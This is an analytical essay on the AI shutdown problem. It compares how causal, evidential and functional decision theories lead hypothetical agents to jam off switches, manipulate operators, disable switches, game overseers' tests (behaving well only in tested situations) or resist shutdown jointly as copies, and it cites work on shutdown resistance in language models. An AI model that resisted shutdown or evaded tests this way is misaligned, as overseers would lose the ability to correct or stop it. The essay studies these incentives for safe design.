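# How causal, evidential and other decision theories change an agent's incentives about its off switch

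## The off-switch problem and the decision theories that bear on it

The off-switch problem, usually called the shutdown problem in the literature, is the problem of designing an artificial agent that works toward a goal and still lets people turn it off. It is a small part of the problem of corrigibility. An agent is corrigible if it tolerates or helps its makers' attempts to correct it, whether by stopping it, repairing it or giving it a different goal. Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose among its options. It bears on the off switch because two agents with the same goal and the same beliefs can value an act differently if one counts only what the act would cause and the other counts everything the act would be evidence for.

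### Why a goal favours staying on

Suppose a machine's only goal is to sort as many parcels as it can. Each parcel sorted adds one unit of utility, a measure of how well an outcome serves the goal. The machine sorts 1,000 parcels in a full day, but there is a one-in-five chance that its operators will shut it down before it starts. If it leaves the switch alone, it can expect to sort 0.8 × 1,000 = 800 parcels. If it first jams the switch, which takes the time needed to sort 50 parcels, it will certainly sort 950. An agent that maximises expected utility (the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) jams the switch, and would do so whenever jamming took less time than sorting 200 parcels. It does this because it has to be running to sort parcels, not because it fears death. An agent also has to be running to do nearly anything else a designer might ask for, which is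 why Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015) conclude in *Corrigibility* that almost any utility function gives an agent incentives to prevent its own shutdown.

An AI trying to avoid shutdown may target something other than the switch. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong 2010) describes a hypothetical person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first hint of defection. The AI then has reason to take control of the explosives, the detonator or the person. This report uses four terms to distinguish such cases. A press is an order from people to shut down, given by a physical button or a request. An agent resists if it blocks the shutdown or the press, manipulates if it changes the probability of a press by influencing people, and allows shutdown if it interferes with neither the press nor the shutdown and complies.

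*The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that the argument assumes an agent that treats its goal as settled. If the machine suspects that sorting parcels is the wrong goal, it may learn something useful when someone presses the switch, so it may have reason to keep the switch working. The problem also extends beyond thought experiments. *ShutdownMod* (2026) cites a 2026 paper by Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish on shutdown resistance in some frontier language models.

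In the example, a penalty of more than 150 parcels would stop the machine from jamming the switch. But it would not deter the machine from sending the operators a persuasive message, if the designers did not think to list that as an offence, and the machine would still gain 200 parcels if the operators never pressed the switch. Soares and colleagues object to penalties because the agent keeps its reason to influence its programmers and gains a further reason to look for methods that fall outside the written definition of deception. They would rather have a system that never looks for such methods. Their objection does not prove that every penalty must fail, but it explains why most work on the off switch tries to remove the incentive instead of outweighing it with a penalty.

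### A model in three steps

To study the incentive, Soares and colleagues reduce the situation to three steps. The agent takes a first action, a1. People then either press the off switch or don't, and the agent makes an observation, o, that reveals whether they did. Finally, the agent takes a second action, a2. For the parcel machine, a1 might be jamming the switch, writing to its operators, or building a second machine. Its a2 is either shutting down or continuing to sort.

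The designers start with two utility functions. The normal utility, U_N, is what the agent should maximise if the switch is not pressed. It is the designers' first attempt at writing down what they want, and they do not trust it, so they include a switch. The shutdown utility, U_S, is what the agent should maximise if the switch is pressed. The designers must combine the two into a single function U(a1, o, a2).

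One solves the model backwards. For each first act and each observation, find the second act that gives the highest utility, and call it a2\*. Then value each first act by averaging over what the agent might observe:

value of a1 = Σ p(o ; a1) × U(a1, o, a2\*), summed over all observations o

Here p(o ; a1) is the probability of the observation o if the agent takes the act a1. The first act can change the probability that the switch is pressed, so if U is higher with a press than without one, or the reverse, the agent has a reason to make the higher-U case more likely.

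Soares and colleagues ask five things of the combined utility function:

1. After a press, the agent shuts down.
2. The agent has no incentive to prevent a press.
3. The agent has no incentive to cause a press, whether by pushing the button itself or by getting people to push it.
4. The agent has reason to build subagents (other agents or programs that it creates or sets running) and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
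5. Otherwise the agent maximises normal utility.

Without the last item the problem would be trivial, since a machine that does nothing meets the other four. The ban on causing a press matters because an agent that gains from shutdown and cannot reach its own button might do something alarming on purpose so that people push it. *Corrigibility* proves that an agent will sacrifice utility to prevent a press if its payoff for shutting down is too low, and to cause one if the payoff is too high, so changing the payoff to satisfy one ban can violate the other.

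*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the list's ban on causing a press, because an agent whose acts would lead to catastrophe may do well to encourage its own shutdown. It also asks for compliance only in specified circumstances. That seems fair about what people want from such an agent, but a designer who drops the ban will need some other protection against an agent that misbehaves to get itself switched off. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward, maximised in the ordinary way, can meet all five requirements across a broad class of decision problems. It instead uses several rewards in strict order of priority, with the task reward below the safety rewards.

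### Conditioning, intervening and the three decision theories

The expression p(o ; a1), "the probability of a press if the agent jams the switch", can mean two things, and the three decision theories differ on which one to use.

Fusco, in *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist*, illustrates the two meanings with a watch. Learning that you own a Rolex is good evidence that you are rich, but bringing it about that you own one makes you poorer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people in a town of 1,000 are rich, and that 50 of the rich and 9 of the other 900 own a Rolex. Since 50 of the 59 owners are rich, the probability that an owner is rich is about 85%. If everyone in town were then given a free Rolex, the probability that a resident is rich would still be 10%.

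Selecting the people who own watches is called conditioning, and handing out watches is called intervening. E[U | X] is the average of U over the cases where X is found to hold. E[U | do(X)] is the average of U over all cases, with X set from outside. Intervening changes X and whatever X causes, and leaves everything else as it was. The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

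With this notation each theory takes one line. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, give the three in essentially this form, apart from a term for the agent's observations:

- Evidential decision theory (EDT): choose the act a with the highest E[U | a].
- Causal decision theory (CDT): choose the act a with the highest E[U | do(a)].
- Functional decision theory (FDT): choose the act a with the highest E[U | do(FDT(P, G) = a)].

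In the last line, P stands for the agent's beliefs, G for a graph of what depends on what, and FDT(P, G) for the output of the agent's decision procedure when it runs on them. An FDT agent therefore imagines a change in the result of a computation and in everything that depends on that result: its own act, the acts of its copies, and any accurate prediction of what it will do. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent and its predictor to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither influences the other, but nobody would imagine them giving different answers to the same sum.

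### Newcomb's problem

The physicist William Newcomb devised the standard case for telling the theories apart, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she expected the agent to take only that box, or left it empty if she expected the agent to take both. Let dollars stand for utility, and let p be the agent's probability that the opaque box is already full.

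| Theory | Opaque box only | Both boxes | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | 0.99 × 1,000,000 = 990,000 | 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000 | One box |
| CDT | p × 1,000,000 | p × 1,000,000 + 1,000 | Both boxes |
| FDT | 990,000 | 11,000 | One box |

The CDT agent treats the money as either already there or not. Intervening on the act doesn't change p, so taking the second box adds $1,000 whatever p is. The EDT agent conditions on its act, and taking one box is strong evidence that the box is full. The FDT agent gets the same figures as the EDT agent, but for a different reason. The prediction depends on the output of its decision procedure, so when it imagines a different output, it also imagines a different prediction.

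EDT and FDT agree here, but they disagree in a case where smoking does not cause cancer and a hidden lesion causes both cancer and a love of smoking. In the version that Yudkowsky and Soares use, smoking is worth 1,000 and escaping cancer is worth 1,000,000. People with the lesion have a 99% chance of cancer, and people without it have a 1% chance. Suppose that 80% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers have the lesion. Conditioning on each choice gives an expected value of 207,000 for smoking and 794,000 for abstaining, so an EDT agent abstains. CDT and FDT agents both smoke. The lesion does not compute or predict anyone's decision, so they treat the chance of cancer as the same either way, and smoking adds 1,000.

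Abstaining gives the EDT agent better news about its health without making it any healthier. Lewis (1988) made this complaint about noncausal decision theory in general in *Causal decision theory*, first published in 1981, writing that in Newcomb problems it recommends "an irrational policy of managing the news". Managing the news means acting so as to receive good evidence without making the good outcome any more likely. Gallow writes in *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News* that under CDT an agent should improve the world it finds itself in, while under EDT it should give itself good news about that world.

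Defenders of EDT have two main replies. The first is that agents who take one box end up rich. Causal theorists answer that the predictor is rewarding irrationality, and some add that it would be rational to develop beforehand a disposition to take one box, even though doing so is still a mistake. The second reply is the tickle defence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* traces to Ellery Eells. An agent who knows her own beliefs and desires has already noticed the craving that the lesion produces, so her choice adds no evidence about the lesion, and EDT gives the same advice as CDT. Lewis and others object that some agents lack this self-knowledge. Someone designing an artificial agent would have to show that the agent has it before relying on the defence.

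Nobody has a general method for drawing FDT's graph G when the dependence in it is logical, which requires working out what else would be different if a given computation had a different result. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Levinstein and Soares (2020) later made the case for FDT in a philosophy journal, in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, but critics reject its starting point. *On Functional Decision Theory* maintains that taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem is rational, even in a version where both boxes are transparent and nearly everyone who takes both leaves with only $1,000.

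A designer can leave the dispute over rationality open, because only the agent's behaviour matters for the switch. EDT, CDT and FDT give equal values whenever the act is correlated only with things that it causes. In the parcel example, the act is linked to the shutdown only through jamming's effect on the switch, so all three theories give 800 and 950, and all three agents jam the switch. Changing the decision theory can make a difference only if the act is linked to the switch being pressed in some other way, for instance because the operators try to predict what the agent will do.

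### Two places for a decision theory

So far, a decision theory has been the agent's rule of choice, which determines how its act enters the expectation. The difference between conditioning and intervening also matters if designers write a supposition about the press into the objective, for instance by scoring the agent on the normal utility it would get with no press. As in the Rolex example, "with no press" can mean either conditioning on there being no press or intervening to prevent it.

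In the parcel example, suppose the labels are clean on half the days, when the machine can sort 1,000 parcels, and smudged on the other half, when it can sort only 200. The operators see the labels before deciding whether to press the off switch, and they press it on 80% of the smudged days and 20% of the clean ones. Of the days without a press, four in five are therefore clean, so conditioning on no press gives an expected normal utility of 0.8 × 1,000 + 0.2 × 200 = 840. Intervening to prevent a press, as if somebody had cut the wire to the button every morning, gives 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.5 × 200 = 600. Conditioning gives 240 more because the absence of a press is evidence that the labels are clean, even though it doesn't make them clean.

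None of this arithmetic depended on how the machine evaluates its own acts. A CDT agent could maximise either of these:

- E[U_N | do(a), no press]
- E[U_N | do(a), do(no press)]

An agent with the upper formula chooses causally, but the supposition built into its formula is evidential. If it could get the operators to press the off switch on every smudged day, its score would rise from 840 to 1,000 without its sorting any more parcels. Doing so would be managing the news, even though the agent would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem.

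The combination appears in *Corrigibility*, in the formula for utility indifference, a remedy the paper examines. The formula treats the agent's act as something the agent does, writing it after a semicolon, but conditions on the press, writing it after a conditioning bar. Soares and colleagues noticed that the resulting behaviour resembles EDT, cited Lewis's complaint about EDT, and suggested that counterfactual reasoning might help in place of conditional reasoning. Replacing an evidential rule of choice with a causal one would not fix this fault, because it is in the agent's objective.

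Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, try the opposite repair, changing the agent's objective and leaving its decision rule alone. In their example, a robot at a concert is meant to give wristbands to adults at the door, and it later earns reward by serving drinks to people who wear one. If the robot maximises the sum of its rewards, it gives everybody a wristband, because this earns about 0.99 per visitor, compared with about 0.50 for judging ages as honestly as it can. In one of their remedies, the reward for drinks depends on the verdict of a human who checks a random 1% of visitors for ID. The robot cannot influence that verdict, so it goes back to judging by age while still maximising the sum of its rewards.

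In this field, "evidential" and "causal" can describe either an agent's objective or its decision theory. *translation counterfactual* considers an AI whose act raises the probability of a press from 1/2 to 3/4, and describes an "evidential" and a "causal" way to make the AI indifferent to that change. In the evidential version, the AI behaves as if the probability had stayed at 1/2. In the causal version, a separate, improbable event forces or blocks the press. Both terms describe the AI's objective here, as "causal" also does in the title of *Two problems with causal-counterfactual utility indifference*, and neither indicates whether the agent itself follows EDT or CDT.

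Someone who has to design an agent with an off switch, or judge a design, therefore has several questions to answer, and the order matters because the later answers depend on the earlier ones:

1. By what rule does the agent choose, and what would it do about the switch if nobody added a safeguard?
2. What does the agent receive after a press, and does that give it a reason to avoid a press or to seek one?
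3. If the objective contains a supposition about the press, does it condition on the press or intervene on it?
4. Does the agent treat its goal as settled, or can a press teach it something about what people want?
5. Which effects of its acts does the agent count: how far ahead, through which people, and through which subagents?
6. Does a causal influence diagram, a graph of the agent's decisions, chance events and utilities, still show an incentive to control the press?
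7. Does the agent that comes out of training behave as the design predicts?

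## Computing what causal, evidential and functional agents do about the same switch

To compare the theories on one switch, it helps to separate what the agent's act changes from what was already settled before it acted. Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, call the settled part the hidden state, s. It might be whether the overseers distrust the agent, or whether the agent has a fault. EDT and CDT then value an act a as follows, summing over the possible hidden states:

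- EDT: Σ P(s | a) × E[U | s, a]
- CDT: Σ P(s) × E[U | s, a]

EDT differs only in the first factor, where it conditions on the act. FDT, which came later, fits the same pattern, with P(s | do(FDT = a)) as its first factor.

### When the act affects the press only causally

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes a model by the philosopher Elliott Thornley in which an agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or press the button itself. The probability of a press depends on which act it chooses. Suppose the probabilities are 0.3, 0.1 and 1 respectively, and that continuing to run is worth 10 to the agent and shutdown is worth 0. The expected value is then 7 for leaving the button alone, 9 for trying to prevent a press, and 0 for pressing it.

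All three theories give these figures, as they did for the parcel machine, and all three agents try to prevent the press. Nothing settled beforehand influences both the act and the press, so the first factor is P(s) under every theory. To change this behavior, a designer has to change the utilities or the agent's options.

### An agent whose copy the overseers have tested

The next example is constructed for illustration. Before deploying an agent, the overseers put a copy of it in front of an off switch and watch what it does. They flag the agent if the copy disables the switch. The test is 90% accurate: they flag 90% of the agents that will disable their switch and 10% of those that will leave it alone. They watch flagged agents more closely and shut more of them down, so an agent's chance of survival depends on the flag as well as on its act:

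| | Disables the switch | Leaves it alone |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Unflagged | 1.0 | 0.8 |

Running on is again worth 10 and shutdown 0. The agent knows all this but doesn't know whether it has a flag.

A CDT agent gives some probability p to having one. The test is over, so its act can't change p:

- Disable: 10 × (0.5p + 1.0(1 − p)) = 10 − 5p
- Leave alone: 10 × (0.2p + 0.8(1 − p)) = 8 − 6p

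Disabling is better by 2 + p, so the CDT agent disables its switch whatever p is.

An EDT agent treats its act as evidence about what its copy did:

- Disable: 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 5.5
- Leave alone: 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.4

The EDT agent leaves the switch alone, and the test doesn't have to be very accurate for this. If the test's accuracy is q, disabling the switch is worth 10 − 5q and leaving it alone is worth 2 + 6q, so the agent leaves it alone once q exceeds 8/11, or about 73%. Everitt and colleagues make the general point that a predictor need not be much better than chance if the stakes are high enough, and add that someone predicting an AI may have its source code.

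However, the overseers must be 90% accurate for each act separately, a condition that Fusco states for predictors in general. Suppose that nine agents in ten disable their switches and the overseers flag every agent. The overseers are right 90% of the time, but the flag does not depend on what the agent does. An EDT agent then compares 5 with 2 and disables the switch.

An FDT agent also calculates 7.4 and 5.5 if the test ran the agent's decision procedure on the same information, because the copy's act then depends on the same output. But the overseers might reach the same accuracy another way, such as by flagging agents according to which company trained them. MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* makes this objection with a predictor who knows only that Scots tend to take one box in Newcomb's problem and the English tend to take two. This predictor isn't running anybody's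 algorithm, so on the natural reading, an FDT agent ignores the correlation and chooses as a CDT agent would. In the switch example, the FDT agent would compare 10 − 5p with 8 − 6p and disable the switch, while the EDT agent would still leave it alone.

The overseers would also need to know what counts as the same procedure. MacAskill doubts that there is a fact about this. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign wherever an ordinary one shows none, and no sign wherever an ordinary one shows a minus. It computes the same sums as the ordinary one only if the minus sign means "positive" in that country. The practical version of this worry seems to me harder to dismiss than the philosophical one. Overseers may test a compressed copy of the agent, or give the copy different instructions, and FDT as it stands doesn't settle whether the agent should regard that copy's choice as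 its own.

### Choosing a policy before the news

Now suppose the overseers tell the agent that it has a flag. Its act can then give it no further evidence about the flag. CDT and EDT agents both compare 5 for disabling the switch with 2 for leaving it alone, and both disable it, although the EDT agent left the switch alone when it didn't know whether it had a flag.

An agent can avoid this reversal by choosing a policy (a rule that assigns an act to each thing it might learn) and judging the policy by the probabilities it had before learning anything. FDT does this. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that an FDT agent responds to an observation by changing which output it supposes to be different, rather than by conditioning on the observation. Here, that output is the one its procedure gives when the input is "you are flagged".

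Whether this helps depends on what the overseers tested. Suppose they told the copy that it was flagged and watched what it did. If unflagged agents leave their switches alone, a policy of leaving the switch alone when flagged is worth 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 8 = 7.4, and a policy of disabling it when flagged is worth 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 8 = 5.3. So the agent leaves its switch alone even after learning that it is flagged, although disabling the switch would now raise its chance of survival from 0.2 to 0.5.

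But this test has a loophole when the agent can also choose what to do if it is not flagged. The table gives the value of all four policies under two tests. In the narrow test, the overseers watch the copy only after telling it that it is flagged. In the broad test, they try the copy both flagged and unflagged, and flag the agent if the copy disables the switch in either case.

| If flagged | If unflagged | Narrow test | Broad test |
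|---|---|---|---|
| Leave alone | Leave alone | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Disable | Leave alone | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Leave alone | Disable | 9.2 | 2.8 |
| Disable | Disable | 5.5 | 5.5 |

Under the narrow test, the best policy is to behave well when flagged and disable the switch otherwise. The overseers flag only 10% of the agents with that policy, so most of them disable the switch. The broad test removes that policy's advantage, so the safety of an agent that chooses policies depends on which situations its overseers test.

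A CDT agent can reach the same result if it acts early enough. Before the overseers copy it, it can foresee that the copy will disable the switch and that it will probably get a flag, so its prospects are worth 5.5. If it could bind itself to leave the switch alone, and the copy inherited the binding, they would be worth 7.4, so it would give up anything less than 1.9 to be bound. Everitt and colleagues find the same pattern in a version of Newcomb's problem where their CDT agent pays $300,000 to sign a contract, provided it can sign before the prediction. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude more generally that under CDT an agent should stop using CDT in future problems of this kind if it can. They intend this as a criticism of CDT, but it is also a warning to designers that an agent able to rewrite itself may not keep the decision theory it started with.

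Critics think that choosing by policy goes wrong when the agent already knows its situation. In MacAskill's main case, a person must take one of two boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn her to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor, who errs once in a trillion trillion cases, put the bomb on the left because she predicted that the person would go right. Under FDT, the person should take the left box even though she can see the bomb, because someone whose procedure outputs "left" almost never finds a bomb there. MacAskill objects that someone who is certain what each option brings should take the better one.

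The decision theorist Abram Demski replies that the description of the case starts too late. He argues that it should include the predictor, who could have left the box empty, and that "left" is the better policy judged by the probabilities at the beginning. The critics deny that someone looking at a bomb should still care about those probabilities. In the switch example, the overseers side with Demski for a practical reason: they want an agent that accepts 2 when it could have 5, whether or not that is rational.

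### When copies resist together

In a second constructed example, CDT looks safer than EDT and FDT, the reverse of the results so far. Overseers intend to shut down ten copies of an agent. Each copy that resists loses 1, and the overseers will call off the shutdown only if all ten resist, in which case each copy gains 10. The copies decide separately.

A CDT agent that expects the others to comply also complies, because resisting would lower its payoff by 1 and achieve nothing. An EDT agent treats its own choice as evidence of what the other nine will choose, and an FDT agent supposes that all ten outputs change together. Both calculate a payoff of 10 − 1 = 9 for resisting and 0 for complying, so all ten copies resist without exchanging messages.

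Whether the CDT agent complies depends on how likely it thinks the others are to resist. If it assigns probability r to all nine resisting, its expected payoff from resisting is 10r − 1, so it resists once r exceeds 0.1. If it treats the nine as independent of one another, each would have to be about 77% likely to resist. A CDT copy facing shutdown alone would resist, because it gets 9 for resisting and 0 for complying. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond ask in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* whether corrigibility carries over from one agent to several. The example suggests that one agent's compliance or resistance in a test may not predict what several agents would do.

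Real copies are rarely exact, and *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning to agents that are merely similar. It assumes that if one agent switches to a new strategy, each of the others makes the same switch with probability b and otherwise doesn't change. A strategy that everyone follows is then an equilibrium if no agent gains by switching. With b = 0, this is the ordinary Nash equilibrium, in which each agent takes the others' choices as fixed. With b = 1, the agents are exact copies and always play the strategy that is best for them when they all play it.

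If all ten copies are going to comply and one considers resisting, it expects to gain 10b⁹ − 1, which is 5.3 if b is 0.95 and −0.6 if b is 0.7. General compliance is stable only if b is below about 0.77. Kundu and colleagues also prove that in any such equilibrium an agent gets at most R(1 − bⁿ⁻¹) less than it would under the best shared strategy, where n is the number of agents and R is the gap between an agent's best and worst payoffs. Here R is 10, so at b = 0.95 each copy gets at most 3.7 less than the 9 it would get under the best shared strategy. The overseers could make joint resistance less attractive by making the copies less alike or requiring more of them to resist before it succeeds.

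The same researchers tested whether language models respond to similarity in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. They told nine models how similar they were to the other player, as a percentage score, and sampled each decision ten times. Six models always defected at 0% similarity, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini defected at every level, often treating the other player as a separate decision-maker, as CDT recommends. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at a score of 80% and never at higher scores. Cooperation became much harder with more than two players, as one would expect from the term bⁿ⁻¹.

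These experiments show that some models reason in the way the example needs, but not that copies would resist a shutdown together, since no model faced one. Gemini and Claude models responded even to similarity scores that were random noise. Copies may therefore resist jointly if they only believe they are alike, which should worry an overseer who hopes to rely on differences between them.

Agents can also cooperate because they care about one another. According to *On Functional Decision Theory*, a CDT agent will stay silent in a Prisoner's Dilemma with her clone if she minds the clone's sentence as much as her own. In the ten-copies example, a CDT agent that valued every copy's survival equally would value successful resistance at 100. It would resist if it saw more than a 1% chance that the other nine would resist, compared with 10% for a selfish copy. *Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative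 Behavior for AI* (2026) leaves open whether AI agents will value each other only as a means to their goals or also for their own sake. *How to Count AIs* (2026) points out that what they count as survival also matters. If each copy cared only that some copy kept running, overseers could shut down nine of the ten without giving any of them a reason to resist.

FDT can also be the only one of the three theories to recommend resistance. Suppose, again for illustration, that overseers dislike a struggle. They run a copy of the agent to predict, with 90% accuracy, whether it would fight an order to shut down, and they give the order only if they expect it to comply. Fighting lowers the agent's payoff by 1 and always fails. Once the order has come, CDT and EDT agents comply, since 0 is better than −1. As policies, fighting is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1 = 8.9 and complying is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1,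 so an FDT agent fights, sticking to the better policy just as it did when it was flagged and left its switch alone. *On Functional Decision Theory* describes a blackmail case with the same structure, in which under FDT a man should accept ruin instead of paying a blackmailer one dollar, because blackmailers would mostly have avoided a man who doesn't pay.

No decision theory is safer in every case. EDT and FDT agents behave better than a CDT agent when evidence of good behaviour leads to better treatment. They behave worse when several copies can win by resisting together, and an FDT agent also behaves worse when overseers leave alone the agents they fear. To choose a decision theory for safety, a designer would have to know who predicts the agent, how many copies of it exist, and how the overseers respond to their predictions.

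### Several decisions in a row

An agent that runs for a long time makes many choices before and after it meets its switch. EDT can treat such a series in two ways. An agent may condition on its next act alone, or on its whole policy, including what it would do later. Everitt and colleagues define both, along with a causal version. If h is what has happened so far, e what the agent observes next, u(e) the utility of that observation and V the value of going on from there, the value of an act a is:

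- EDT, next act: Σ P(e | h, a) × [u(e) + V(h, a, e)]
- EDT, whole policy: Σ P(e | h, a, π) × [u(e) + V(h, a, e)]
- CDT: Σ P(e | h, do(a)) × [u(e) + V(h, a, e)]

Here π is the agent's policy for all later steps. CDT has only one version because intervening on a later act gives the agent no evidence about anything earlier.

This difference can determine whether the agent disables the switch. Suppose the agent whose copy the overseers tested can look up whether it has a flag before it reaches the switch. Looking carries no penalty and isn't correlated with the flag. The agent initially thinks it has a one-in-four chance of disabling the switch, so it puts the chance of a flag at 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.3. If it looks, it will disable the switch whatever it finds, because disabling is worth 5 rather than 2 with a flag, and 10 rather than 8 without one. If it doesn't look, it will leave the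 switch alone, which has an expected value of 7.4.

An EDT agent that conditions on its next act calculates the expected value of looking as 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 10 = 8.5, so it looks and then disables its switch. If it conditions on its whole policy, it already counts the later disabling as evidence of a flag when deciding whether to look. Looking is then worth only 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 10 = 5.5, so the agent doesn't look and leaves the switch alone. A CDT agent expects 8.5 whether it looks or not, and disables the switch in both cases. Specifying that an agent uses EDT is therefore not enough to determine its behaviour when it can gather information.

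Conditioning on a policy also doesn't commit the agent to following it. Everitt and colleagues require the policy to be time consistent, meaning that each act must still be the best one when the agent comes to take it. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the agent can look into the opaque box before choosing. Under whole-policy EDT, "look, and take one box whatever is there" ties for the best score, but they exclude it because the agent would change its mind after looking. Both kinds of EDT agent decline to look.

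Their example of a disagreement between next-act and whole-policy EDT involves a doctor. Half of all agents have a parasite that lowers their utility by 10 and makes them fond of cats, and the doctor's cure lowers it by 4. Infected agents are less likely to meet a kitten but more likely to pet one if they do. Under next-act EDT, skipping the doctor is worth about −4.3, so the agent goes. Under whole-policy EDT, the agent takes the fact that it would not pet a kitten as evidence that it is healthy. Skipping the doctor is then worth about −3.5, so the agent stays away. By the same reasoning, an agent might refuse an inspection because it would leave its off switch alone and takes this as evidence that it is probably free of faults.

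The result is fragile, though, because it depends on how the paper's model treats a choice that has no effect. A sick agent that meets no kitten still makes this second choice, and the model assigns a probability of only one-half to the option its policy specifies. If that probability were close to 1, skipping the visit would be worth about −5.1 and both agents would go to the doctor. The danger of an agent that reassures itself is real in principle, but it can depend on modelling details that look irrelevant.

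A CDT agent also learns from its own behaviour, because acts it has already taken are evidence under every theory. Suppose it begins with p = 0.3 and disables its switch. After seeing this, it should raise the probability of a flag to 0.9. A further measure that guaranteed its survival, such as hiding a second copy, was worth 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 on top of disabling the switch, and is now worth 5 × 0.9 = 4.5. If taking the measure lowers the agent's utility by 3, the agent now takes it, though it would not have thought this worthwhile before disabling the switch. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) describes a related bet in which a CDT agent that decides one step at a time first takes a risk and then insures against it, and so makes a certain loss.

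### What an agent learns from its own choice

In these examples the agent doesn't fully know what it will do, so it learns something from its choice. According to the tickle defence of EDT, an agent that knows its own motives would not learn this from its act.

Suppose the overseers' test detects how strongly an agent cares about survival. It flags agents that care strongly 90% of the time and those that care weakly 10% of the time, and once the motive is known, the act gives no further evidence about a flag. An EDT agent that knows it cares weakly puts the chance of a flag at 0.1 whatever it does. Disabling the switch is then worth 9.5 and leaving it alone 7.4. If the agent knows it cares strongly, the figures are 5.5 and 2.6. It disables the switch in both cases, as a CDT agent would. The defence stops EDT from giving bad advice about smoking and cancer, but here it removes the agent's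 reason for leaving the switch alone, so better introspection would make this agent less safe.

Under a related proposal, ratification, an agent should choose only what it would still endorse after learning that it had chosen it. Disabling the switch is again the only option that qualifies. If the agent learns that it has decided to leave the switch alone, it concludes that it is probably unflagged, and disabling then looks better by 9.5 to 7.4. If it learns that it has decided to disable the switch, it still prefers disabling, by 5.5 to 2.6.

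Casper adds that the tickle defence can fail even for an agent that knows itself well, if it regards itself as one of a class of agents that decide in a similar way. That seems to fit an agent with a tested copy. The agent can know its motives without yet knowing what its reasoning will conclude, and the copy went through the same reasoning, so their choices may still be correlated. Overseers should expect a self-aware EDT agent to ignore a test that measured a motive, but it is more likely to heed one that ran the whole deliberation.

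An EDT agent can also be too certain about what it will do. It can't condition on an act to which it gives probability zero, and even near-certainty can lead it to choose badly. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an agent choosing between $1 and $100 who believes that she almost always takes the $1, and that she takes the $100 only when a cosmic ray disturbs her brain, in which case she will need a $1,000 check-up. She takes the $1, which confirms her belief. An agent convinced that it leaves its switch alone only when it malfunctions could keep disabling the switch for the same reason. An EDT agent's behaviour thus depends partly on what its training has led it to believe about itself, and Casper suggests that an adversary could exploit this through the training data.

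Beliefs about the button can cause similar trouble. In a discussion of *A Shutdown Problem Proposal*, a commenter recalls an agent that was certain nobody would press its button. The agent could build a mechanism to press the button whenever something went badly, then conclude that nothing would go badly because it was sure the button would not be pressed. The reply classes this as an evidential problem, which an agent using causal interventions avoids.

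Knowing all its own motives doesn't protect an EDT agent from a letter that Yudkowsky and Soares use as a test case. A homeowner has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor, who knows whether the rumour is true, writes to say that he has sent the letter only because exactly one of two things is true: there are no termites and she will pay him $1,000, or there are termites and she won't pay. A CDT or FDT agent refuses, since paying doesn't remove termites. An EDT agent pays because, once she has the letter, paying implies that there are no termites. The predictor could just as easily ask an artificial agent to disable its off switch.

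## Paying the agent for being shut down: utility indifference

The parcel machine jams its switch under all three decision theories because it gets no utility if the switch is pressed. The simplest remedy is to give it some utility for shutting down. In the naive combination, the agent gets its normal utility if the switch isn't pressed. If the switch is pressed, the agent gets a fixed utility c for shutting down and a smaller one for carrying on.

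If the machine leaves the switch alone, it has a one-in-five chance of a press and otherwise sorts 1,000 parcels, so it expects 800 + 0.2c, where c is its compensation for being shut down. If it jams the switch, it is certain to sort 950, so it jams when c is below 750. Suppose it could also throw parcels at its operators, which would take as long as sorting 50 parcels and raise the chance of a press to 0.6. It would then expect 0.4 × 950 + 0.6c = 380 + 0.6c, which makes throwing parcels the best option when c is above 1,050.

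Soares and colleagues prove both results in general, as Theorem 1 for payoffs that are too low and Theorem 2 for payoffs that are too high. The threshold in Theorem 1 is

(v − k) − q × k / δ

Here v is the normal utility of leaving the switch alone if no one presses it, k is the utility lost by performing the manipulative act, q is the chance of no press if the agent leaves the switch alone, and δ is how much the act raises that chance. For jamming, this gives 950 − 0.8 × 50 / 0.2 = 750.

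Any payoff between 750 and 1,050 would keep this machine from jamming its switch or throwing parcels. The safe range shrinks as jamming and throwing lose it fewer parcels. If each means losing only 5, the range runs from 975 to 1,005, and if neither loses any, only 1,000 is safe, which is what the machine would get without a press. That figure also changes during the day. If enough work arrives for 2,000 parcels, a payoff of 1,000 is too low and the machine jams its switch. If a belt breaks and it can sort only 300, the same payoff makes it start throwing parcels.

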